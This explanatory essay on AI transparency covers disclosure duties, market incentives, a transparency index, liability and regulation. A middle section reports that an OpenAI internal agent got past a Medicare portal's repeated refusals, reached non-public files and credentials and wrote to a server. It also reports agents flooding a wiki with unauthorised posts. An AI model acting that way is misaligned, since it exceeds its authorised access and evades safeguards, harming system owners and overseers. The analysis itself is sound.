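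Users need different facts after an injury. Medical Economics' *Pastor sues OpenAI over ChatGPT medical advice* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former pastor who went into intensive care with a massive blood clot in the lungs. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT stopped recommending a clinician and started giving specific diagnoses and treatment plans, which discouraged a trip to the emergency room. The suit claims negligence, among other things, and asks the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until an independent party assesses its safety. Knowing whether and when OpenAI saw this pattern in its own tests would help the pastor show negligence.

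People usually can't avoid an AI system that is used to make decisions about them, but they may be able to contest the result. A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment needs to know that software was used in the decision, what criteria it applied and who can overrule it. The insurer knows these things, but the developer of the underlying model mostly doesn't. Facts about the model, such as a tendency to misread long medical histories, would be more useful to a lawyer who handles hundreds of appeals than to the patient.

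Bystanders can't avoid a system they have never heard of, and they have no decision to appeal. Some can make repairs, such as a website owner who closes the security hole an agent used. But bystanders may not know that anything happened, so they depend heavily on being notified.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

A patient who sees only their own refusal can't tell whether it is a mistake or part of a pattern. In the US, a new Medicare programme called WISeR uses AI to evaluate requests for advance approval of certain treatments. EFF, a digital rights group, sued the government for records of the programme and obtained about 1,000 pages, including contracts with technology companies, internal status reports and complaints from healthcare providers. According to EFF, the records show widespread delays and denials, and include reports of patient harm. The complaints can't establish how much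 of this the AI caused, since a badly run programme can delay treatment without any software. But patients and legislators can use the records to press the government, and few people waiting for treatment could have sued for them.

Journalists face the same difficulty with private insurers. The health news site STAT drew on interviews and hundreds of pages of federal records, court filings and confidential company documents. Its investigation, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, found that predictive tools increasingly influenced decisions about older patients' care, but the algorithms' exact role remained unclear. A patient who wants to appeal needs to know whether a person made the decision or merely approved a prediction.

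The experience with chemical data sheets suggests that unions can act on information that individual workers can't use. A worker who learns that software ranks staff for dismissal may have no option but to leave, while a union can bargain over how the employer uses the software.

Researchers sometimes find harms that nobody has announced. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. TNW reports that nobody had tipped them off, and that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

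The researchers could do this because the wiki kept a public history of its edits. They would have had much more trouble finding an agent that had entered a private server. Incident reports wouldn't solve this problem, because California's SB 53 sends them to a state office, not to the website's owner. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events.

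### An agent in the Medicare portal

The most detailed record of a developer notifying a bystander comes from Australia. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and has a website where anyone can download Medicare statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had trouble finding the figures, tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, and then turned to the Medicare site.

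These are the main dates, mostly from documents that the government released to parliament and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises.

| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal (it is still 18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and evaluation runs |
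| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff read the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness and informs the national cybersecurity authorities |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
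| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI's account changed during September. In the email, OpenAI wrote that the model had run instructions on the server without a private account or password, read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials (passwords and keys). Its first public statement, quoted in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), this post said the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved internal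 files and credentials.

The email and the post are therefore inconsistent about credentials. If Services Australia relied on the email, then for the next 18 days it had less reason to change its passwords.

The government's allegations overlap with OpenAI's later account but put more emphasis on the agent's persistence. Albanese said the site repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got around the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese ordered a review and sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent reached personal records, but no independent body has confirmed this.

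It is also unclear whether the agent had to break in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived code from the site that directed visitors to an address requiring no login, so the agent may simply have gone there. That review of the code came out before OpenAI's post and didn't cover the commands or the credentials, and neither side has released the logs that could settle the question. But the dispute is mainly about blame, and the agency needed to know about the weakness however easy it was to find.

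### What earlier notice would have allowed

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the agent's entry, by Australian dates. (The usual figure of 84 counts from the American date.) OpenAI apparently didn't notice the incident for the first 54 days or so. Even a strict duty to notify would have made no difference during that time, but better monitoring would have. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff.

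OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. If it had written on 12 August, Services Australia could have confirmed the weakness in mid-August and started repairing it about a month sooner. In the meantime, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it, though there is no public evidence that anybody did. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary committee in October that the agency might never have found the weakness alone.

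The Victorian health department had an even simpler fix. OpenAI says its agents found an exposed access key to one of the department's reporting systems. A key like this works for anyone who has it until the owner replaces it, which is usually a small job once they know about the problem. OpenAI told the department on 10 September too.

*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI held off because it wanted to give a full account. That reason has some merit, because a vague warning can waste a lot of work, as the cryptography announcements did. But after a month of investigation, the email still seems to have been wrong or incomplete about credentials. A short warning in August, with corrections as OpenAI learned more, would have helped the agency more. Kwon told the committee that the company had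 learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete.

Only OpenAI could have discovered most of these incidents, because it has the records of what its agents did. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. This supports the premise that outsiders need facts the developer holds.

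Services Australia was also slow. The news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, but also finds that the government's own procedures were not designed to recognise novel incidents of this kind. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. One is to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this doesn't yet create a duty to report.

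Prompt notice can matter even when the recipient has nothing to repair. Suppose an AI agent sent a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the developer took two months to notice. The police would need to know which tip was false so that they could discard it and check whether a detective had followed it up. The notice would be less useful after two months, because a detective who takes a tip seriously will probably act on it within days or weeks. If the tip named someone, the police might question an innocent person, who would have no way of knowing that an AI model had invented the lead.

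### Data on use and harm

A notice covers one incident, so to judge how common a harm is, people need figures that cover all of a model's users. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how well 13 organisations publish such information, based on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, rated progress since 2025 on four practices, separately for the leaders in each practice and for the rest of the field.

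| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about use | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Support and share research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share feedback from users | Moderate | Moderate |

(The organisation's summary gives both ratings for the rest of the field on information about use.)

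The public now has more data than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but it doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report sexual images of children that users generate or upload, but the public doesn't know how common other misuse is. Some companies voluntarily report security incidents, which helps others detect threats sooner. Partnership on AI found that companies often overlook broader harms to users and society, and that they put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about other safety concerns.

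A rate of harm is the number of harmful cases divided by the total number of cases. For example, 1,000 dangerous answers to medical questions would be a rate of 1 in 1,000 if people asked a million such questions, but 1 in a million if they asked a billion. Companies have become better at publishing the total. Without the number of harmful cases, a patient can't tell whether the pastor's experience, if it happened as alleged, was rare or common.

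Data on use can still inform policy. Suppose, to use invented figures, they showed that bookkeepers hand over whole tasks to AI in 70% of their conversations and nurses in 20%. A labour ministry with money for one retraining scheme would have a reason to look at bookkeeping first. It would also need employment statistics, because a bookkeeper who hands over a task may lose their job or take on more clients. According to Partnership on AI, companies are already pointing to risks for entry-level workers and changes in the skills employers want. A college could take these into account when it revises a course. If most students who asked AI for help with coursework wanted finished essays instead of explanations, an exam board would have a stronger case for supervised exams.

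Companies also choose which data to publish. In a paper about what it calls the capability overhang, OpenAI uses ChatGPT data to argue that many people use only a small part of what its models can do, and that governments and companies should help them use more. It measures how deeply people use the models by how much effort the model puts into answering. That is a reasonable measure of how hard the questions are, but it doesn't show whether the answers helped. A company that sells AI has an interest in measures that suggest people use too little of it, so a ministry should want access to other measures as well.

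These data have a large gap for open-weight models. A developer that hosts its own model can study how people use it without compromising their privacy. But Alibaba learns nothing from the conversations at the European hospital that runs Qwen, so only the hospital could publish figures about them.

### Are people owed notice they can't use?

So far, the case for telling people has depended on what they could do with the information. Another view is that people are sometimes owed notice even if they can do nothing with it. If a neighbour used your spare key to walk around your house while you were away, you would expect them to tell you, even if they took nothing and you had already changed the lock. It was your house, and by staying silent they would be deciding for you that the visit didn't matter. On this view, a patient should learn that software helped to delay her treatment even if the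 treatment has since gone ahead and she has nothing left to appeal.

The opposing view is that transparency matters only for its results. Notices take up people's attention, and some frighten people for no benefit. A letter telling everyone with a Medicare card that an AI agent had entered a statistics website, apparently without seeing anyone's records, would worry some people and lead others to ignore the next letter. The same effort might do more good if it went into finding the next weakness.

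This argument is convincing against the letter but weak against telling the agency. It also assumes that whoever sends the notice can judge whether it would be useful. OpenAI's agents had failed to get non-public data from the agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the company decided that their activity there fell below its thresholds for disclosure. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI hasn't said what those thresholds are. The developer doesn't know what else the recipient has seen on its servers, and it has a reason to judge the incident trivial. Someone who cares only about results could therefore still support a general rule that developers must tell a system's owner whenever an agent enters the system without permission, or tries to.

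The moral claim is strongest when something happens to a particular person or organisation, such as a decision about their treatment or an intrusion into their server. They are owed an account of that event. The moral claim doesn't entitle every member of the public to a model's test results, so the case for sharing those has to rest on their usefulness. It also doesn't require a developer to publish a weakness before the owner has repaired it, because the developer can tell the owner first.

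If people are owed notice whether or not they can use it, a company has to make a reasonable effort to reach someone who will understand the message. The neighbour wouldn't have told you much by leaving a note in a drawer you rarely open. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that staff checked once a day, at an agency whose security operations centre is open around the clock.

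## Do developers disclose enough without being required to?

A legal duty to disclose would be unnecessary if companies lost enough business by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates how this could happen with a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise shows that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

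Suppose that the quality of AI models ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every developer stays silent, each receives 50, so those with models above 50 gain by publishing their test results. The average quality among the silent developers is then 25, so those above 25 publish too. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it continues until only the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain by publishing.

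The result changes if publishing costs something. Call the cost *c*, and suppose that every developer below some quality *t* stays silent. Buyers value these developers at their average, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

If publishing costs 10, every developer with a quality below 20 stays silent, and if it costs 30, every developer below 60 does. At a cost of 30, a developer with a quality of 59 would keep 29 if it published but gets 30 by staying silent, so buyers can't tell it from one with a quality of 5. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes.

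### Why silence can pay

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind complete unravelling, in which all but the lowest-quality sellers disclose voluntarily. Three of these assumptions are doubtful for AI: that disclosure is free, that sellers know the quality of their own products, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

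Much of the harm a developer risks by disclosing information comes from readers who aren't its customers. Listing its training data may help copyright holders sue it, and Anthropic has already paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. If a developer explains how it trained a model, it may also help competitors build a better one.

Buyers also struggle to judge what they read. Grossman's argument covers facts that anyone can check, such as the weight of a diamond, but not a promise that the diamond will make the buyer happy. "Our model is safe" is closer to that promise. Even with simple facts, people don't distrust silence enough. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants who could share private information with others revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others trusted silence too much unless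 they got repeated feedback. A hospital gets little feedback of this kind, because it may never learn what a developer left out. In the example above, if buyers assumed that a silent developer was average for the whole market, every developer below 50 could stay silent without looking worse than average.

A developer that publishes no result may not have run the test. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises the economist Ronald Dye's finding that sellers with bad results can hide among those with none. Suppose that half of the developers in the example haven't tested their models, and publishing is free. Buyers then value a model with no published result at about 41, and every developer that scored below 41 withholds its result. Making developers publish every result could also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin suggest that a drug company might study side effects less if it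 had to disclose all its findings. A disclosure rule therefore works better if it also requires the test.

Finally, unravelling depends on buyers paying less for a worse product. An honest marketing firm has no reason to pay less for a model because it can also write convincing fraudulent emails, and the people who receive those emails aren't customers, so they can't refuse to buy it. Buyers' interests may also conflict with the public's, for example if a model with weaker safeguards refuses fewer of its customers' requests.

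An entire industry can also benefit from withholding information. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful, because disclosure could reduce demand for every brand. Hotz and Xiao add that firms may withhold information even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can lead to stronger price competition.

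### What 13 companies disclosed

The best measure of what developers publish is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to aim for the top. That is some market pressure to disclose, but far less than complete unravelling would require.

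Companies disclosed least about the contents of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average. They averaged 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' impact. But they averaged 69% for acceptable use policies, which can protect a company in a dispute with a customer.

The index gives a point for an organisation chart and a point for testing risks before release, but only the second would help a hospital decide how to use a model. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a hospital has the information it needs, and the indicators on testing are more relevant here.

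| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Whether its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its test questions | 0 |

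This is roughly what we would expect if companies published whatever helped them sell, since capability scores attract customers and risk results can lead to lawsuits. The last row also makes the capability scores harder to trust, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data.

### How much of the decline is real?

The index's average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but much of the fall reflects changes in which companies were scored rather than companies becoming more secretive. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about 6 points on average. The rest of the fall comes from the absence of five companies that the researchers scored in 2024 but not in 2025.

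Even the 6 points are partly due to a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified and nine stayed the same. A company could once earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but now had to list the ones it had specifically trained for. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped writing their own reports for the index, so the researchers had to work from public information. The researchers' reports scored about half as much as the companies' own, partly because a company can reveal facts that outsiders can't find.

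But some of the decline is real. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said how much data it had trained on, but neither did so in 2025. Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions and give them time to switch, but its 2025 disclosure described no such protocol for its newer models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to write a report when asked fell from 74% to 30%.

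The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models that companies have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and came out before California's SB 53 took effect and the EU could fine developers. It is therefore a good guide to what companies disclosed under little legal pressure, but not to what they disclose now. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Partnership on AI found that leading companies had become more open about how people use their models, but Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

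Companies do volunteer valuable information when it also suits them. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes Anthropic's regular reports on misuse it has disrupted. The September 2026 report included a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other developers can use these cases to recognise similar misuse. But a company that reports misuse it stopped also makes itself look vigilant, and it can't report misuse it failed to notice.

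### Business customers and open weights

The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. One likely reason is that a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it asks more questions, and it has staff who can understand the answers. This is partly why IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday is unlikely to ask where the training data came from.

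This fits the idea that informed buyers make disclosure worthwhile, but four companies are a small sample and Amazon scored only 39. The top three may also have less to lose by disclosing. IBM says its model cost about $10 million to build, so rivals with far larger budgets may have little interest in copying it. The researchers note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

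Developers that publish their models' weights averaged 50, compared with 35 for the others. Scores varied widely among those that publish weights, with IBM and AI21 Labs at 95 and 66 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba between 26 and 32. Weights let outsiders run and test a model, but they don't come with a record of what the developer trained it on or which problems appeared in testing. Alibaba scored zero on all five risk indicators for Qwen 3, the family of models that the European hospital runs on its own servers. The hospital can examine the model as closely as it likes, but it has to look for weaknesses without much help from Alibaba.

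### The developers' reasons for silence

In the index, Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google declined to disclose information for 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that competitors could work out how Google builds its models by combining a figure for computing power with the number of parameters, the model's design and a summary of the training data.

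This is a reasonable objection to publishing all four, but a weaker one to publishing only the first. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies start with that one number for each model, since they already know it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company wants to "be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

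Trade secrets are an even weaker reason to withhold the information hospitals need. A competitor that learns that a model misses 10% of urgent messages learns almost nothing about how to build one, though it could use the figure in its sales pitch. The conflict between trade secrecy and disclosure is much harder to avoid when regulators and auditors need the information, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's November study showed. Disclosing it to them confidentially is the obvious compromise.

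Companies also cite security as a reason to withhold information. Some details about safeguards would help attackers, but that doesn't justify saying nothing about security. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point, and the researchers think disclosure at that level weakens security little, if at all.

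Writing the reports seems manageable. Companies had four to six weeks to write them, and one declined because its team was too busy. But IBM can answer nearly every question about a $10 million model, so a developer that spends far more on a model can presumably find the staff. Some facts are hard to measure, though. Google points out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact, so a published figure could mislead people who compare companies.

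For developers, lawsuits are probably a bigger cost of disclosure than paperwork. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical result that if cost is the only reason for silence, making everyone disclose costs society more than it is worth. This is a good argument against requiring unnecessary forms, because the time spent filling them in benefits no one. It applies less to damages, because the money goes to someone else. If a developer knew that its model missed urgent symptoms and a patient was injured as a result, the developer would lose the compensation but the patient would receive it. The developer therefore has a strong private reason to stay silent, which the public has no reason to support.

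The last reason is that models change so quickly that a report may soon be out of date. That is true, but all 13 companies already publish a log of changes, and a developer can rerun its automated tests on each new version. A company may be more worried about setting a precedent. Once it has published a good result, customers will expect one for the next version, even if that version does worse, and a hospital would find the worse result more useful.

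### Could buyers and insurers demand it?

A large customer, such as a hospital chain or a government department, can make test results and advance notice of updates a condition of buying, even if the developer doesn't publish them. The developer can answer in confidence, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets, and the customer can sue if the answers are false. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, recommend using purchasing standards in this way, along with insurance, audits and investors' own checks. They don't claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

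Insurers could press customers to ask developers for test results, including customers who hadn't thought to ask. An insurer might charge a hospital less if the hospital has the model's miss rate from the developer and a plan for checking the model's work, or refuse to cover a hospital that lacks them. Tomei and colleagues point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers charge companies with poor security more or deny them cover. However, the insurer's customer is the hospital, which can't hand over test results it never received. To get them, the insurer would need enough hospitals to demand them from the developer.

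Insurers also face an unusual problem when many customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 500 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about five a year and will almost never see more than 15. But if a single fault in a shared model would cause all the claims, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $500 million in one year out of 100. The average is $5 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $500 million loss. To tell which case applies, the insurer would need to know which customers use which model and how the model fails.

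A developer might offer to pay for failures instead of explaining them. In Grossman's paper, a warranty can replace disclosure if buyers can't check a product's quality but can see when it breaks down. According to Tomei and colleagues, some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited indemnities (promises to cover their losses) to keep sales up. An indemnity gives the supplier a reason to prevent failures but gives the customer less reason to ask about them. A hospital with a full indemnity might not pay for a second reader, and a payment after a missed emergency does little for the patient's health.

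Small customers have little bargaining power, so a rural clinic may have to buy through a larger group that negotiates for its members. A large hospital may also not share what it learns in confidence, so another hospital has to negotiate for the same facts or do without them. People outside the contract get only what the parties choose to tell them.

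## Does transparency let developers pass responsibility to others?

A contract that discloses a model's miss rate to a hospital can also make the hospital responsible for checking the model's work. If the model then overlooks a heart attack, the developer can reply that it warned the hospital. Some critics therefore think transparency benefits developers. A developer that can point to a warning escapes some of the blame for harm, and expecting this gives it less reason to make the model safer.

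Some companies already pass on losses by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent. Small companies are especially exposed because, as Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a small business selling an AI service may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A contract can make that business responsible for a fault in the underlying model even if it has no means to retrain the model.

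### When a warning replaces a repair

Suppose 500 hospitals each receive 1,000 urgent messages and use a triage model that misses 100 of them at each hospital. As before, each miss costs 1 unit and a second reader costs a hospital 50. The developer could spend 10,000 units retraining the model so that it misses only 20 messages per hospital. The remaining misses would cost another 10,000 units, for a total of 20,000. If the developer sends a warning instead, the hospitals hire second readers for a total of 25,000 units. Retraining is cheaper overall, but the warning costs the developer almost nothing.

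Lawsuits by patients wouldn't correct this, because the second readers catch every miss and no patient is injured. The hospitals could correct it by paying less for the model. A hospital that knows about the fault should pay 30 units less for the faulty model than for the repaired one, which needs no second reader but costs the hospital 20 units in misses. Across 500 hospitals, the developer would lose 15,000 units of revenue, so it would do better to spend 10,000 on the repair.

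In this case, the warning strengthens the developer's incentive, as long as the hospitals can bargain or switch to a competitor. If a long contract locks them in, the developer keeps its revenue and the objection holds.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a related problem as a game. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more, and the two companies' profits are:

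Developer: *U*₀ = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist: *U*₁ = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ (beta) is the safety of the model when the developer hands it over, and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue *r*, and the developer receives a share δ (delta) of it. The cost factors *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because the cost grows with the square of the amount added, each further improvement costs more than the last. The developer chooses β₀ first, and the specialist sees it before deciding how much safety to add. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

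In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two companies bargain over the share before they invest. For simplicity, this example fixes the share at one half and sets *r* to 4 and both cost factors to 1. Each company then receives 2 units of revenue for every unit of safety in the finished product, whichever of them added it. Adding an amount *x* costs *x*², so the cost of adding slightly more is 2*x* per unit. Each company stops when this reaches 2, at *x* = 1. The finished product has a safety of 2, and each company makes a profit of 4 − 1 = 3.

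Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 1.8 and holds only the specialist responsible. The product was already safer than that, but the developer can add no safety of its own under this rule, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 anyway. The developer loses 0.4 units of revenue but saves 1 unit of cost. The specialist's profit falls to 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36, which is still better than walking away.

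| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, and the developer must reach 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finished product must reach 4, and the developer must reach 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the developer adds nothing, it earns twice the floor (the minimum required of the specialist). That is more than its original profit of 3 when the floor is above 1.5, so any floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe than having no rule. A floor below 1.5 changes nothing. Above 2, the specialist would drop out if it had to do all the work, so the developer has to contribute. With a floor of 2.5, for example, the developer adds about 0.26, which makes the product safer than it would be without a rule but leaves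 the specialist with no profit.

A floor of 1 on the developer removes the problem. Higher floors on both companies can raise both companies' profits, as in the table's last row. The companies couldn't achieve this just by promising to add more, because once the developer had added 2, the specialist would earn 5 instead of 4 by adding only 1, and the developer's profit would fall to 2. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

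Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor can backfire with other numbers too. In every game of this simple form where both companies get some of the revenue, there is a weak floor that reduces safety if it applies only to the specialist. They also found the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. However, the model assumes that safer products earn more, which isn't true of every AI product.

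### What the game implies about disclosure

The game is about duties to make a product safe, and the developer cuts back because only the specialist has that duty. Disclosure plays no part in this result. The specialist already knows how safe the model is, so telling it more wouldn't stop the developer from cutting back. The specialist's knowledge doesn't cause the cutback either, since both companies invest when there is no rule.

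A warning could create the same problem if it changed who is responsible. For example, after a developer warns hospitals about missed symptoms, courts might excuse the developer and treat any hospital without a second reader as negligent. The warning would then work like a floor on the specialist alone, and the developer could rely on hospitals to catch what its AI model misses. The problem doesn't arise if the developer's duties stay the same after the warning. This is a fair inference from the theoretical model, but it isn't evidence of how AI companies behave.

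### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the *least-cost avoider*. With 500 hospitals, the developer is the least-cost avoider, because retraining costs less in total than second readers. With only 100, the hospitals would be, because retraining would cost 12,000 units, including the cost of the remaining misses, and second readers would cost 5,000. A developer with many customers will therefore often be the least-cost avoider for faults it can repair centrally.

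In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a slightly different test, which puts the cost of accidents on whoever is best placed to compare it with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the comparison. A hospital can't make this comparison without knowing a model's miss rate, but perhaps it can once the developer discloses the rate. Passing on some responsibility is then reasonable if the hospital also has an affordable remedy. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" shouldn't shift responsibility, because it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to hire anyone.

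### Warnings in American law

American law has long had to deal with companies that make only part of a product. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the supplier of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. A company that sells a valve with no defects is therefore not usually responsible if the boiler it goes into is badly designed.

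An AI developer could make the same argument about a badly designed chatbot that a hospital built on its model. The argument would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped design the chatbot, or if the model itself tended to overlook urgent symptoms. Courts developed these rules for physical goods, so it is unclear how they will apply them to AI models.

Drug makers are a closer parallel. They usually have to warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor chooses the drug and knows the patient's condition. Lawyers call this the *learned intermediary* rule. But the warning has to be adequate. The maker must also warn patients directly if it has reason to know that no doctor will be able to reduce the risk, as can happen in a mass vaccination.

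In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the maker of a nausea drug for Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm after a clinic injected her with it. The drug's label, which the federal drug regulator had approved, warned about the danger but didn't tell clinicians to avoid the riskier way of giving the drug. The equivalent for a triage model would be a warning about missed symptoms that didn't mention that most of the misses were in messages written by relatives. A court following the same reasoning might not let the developer blame the hospital.

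Even a clear warning may not excuse a bad design. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes two American cases in which warnings alone did not protect companies. In Compliance Magazine's *Do Warnings Make a Product Safe?* explains that a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. If retraining would have cut the misses from 100 to 20 at a modest price, a patient could argue that the developer should have retrained the model, whatever it told the hospital. The article objects that manufacturers can't predict how juries will apply such a subjective test. That uncertainty might lead developers to publish long lists of warnings in the hope that one will help in court.

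### How EU law divides responsibility

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The company then takes over the provider's responsibility from the original supplier, which is no longer the provider of that system.

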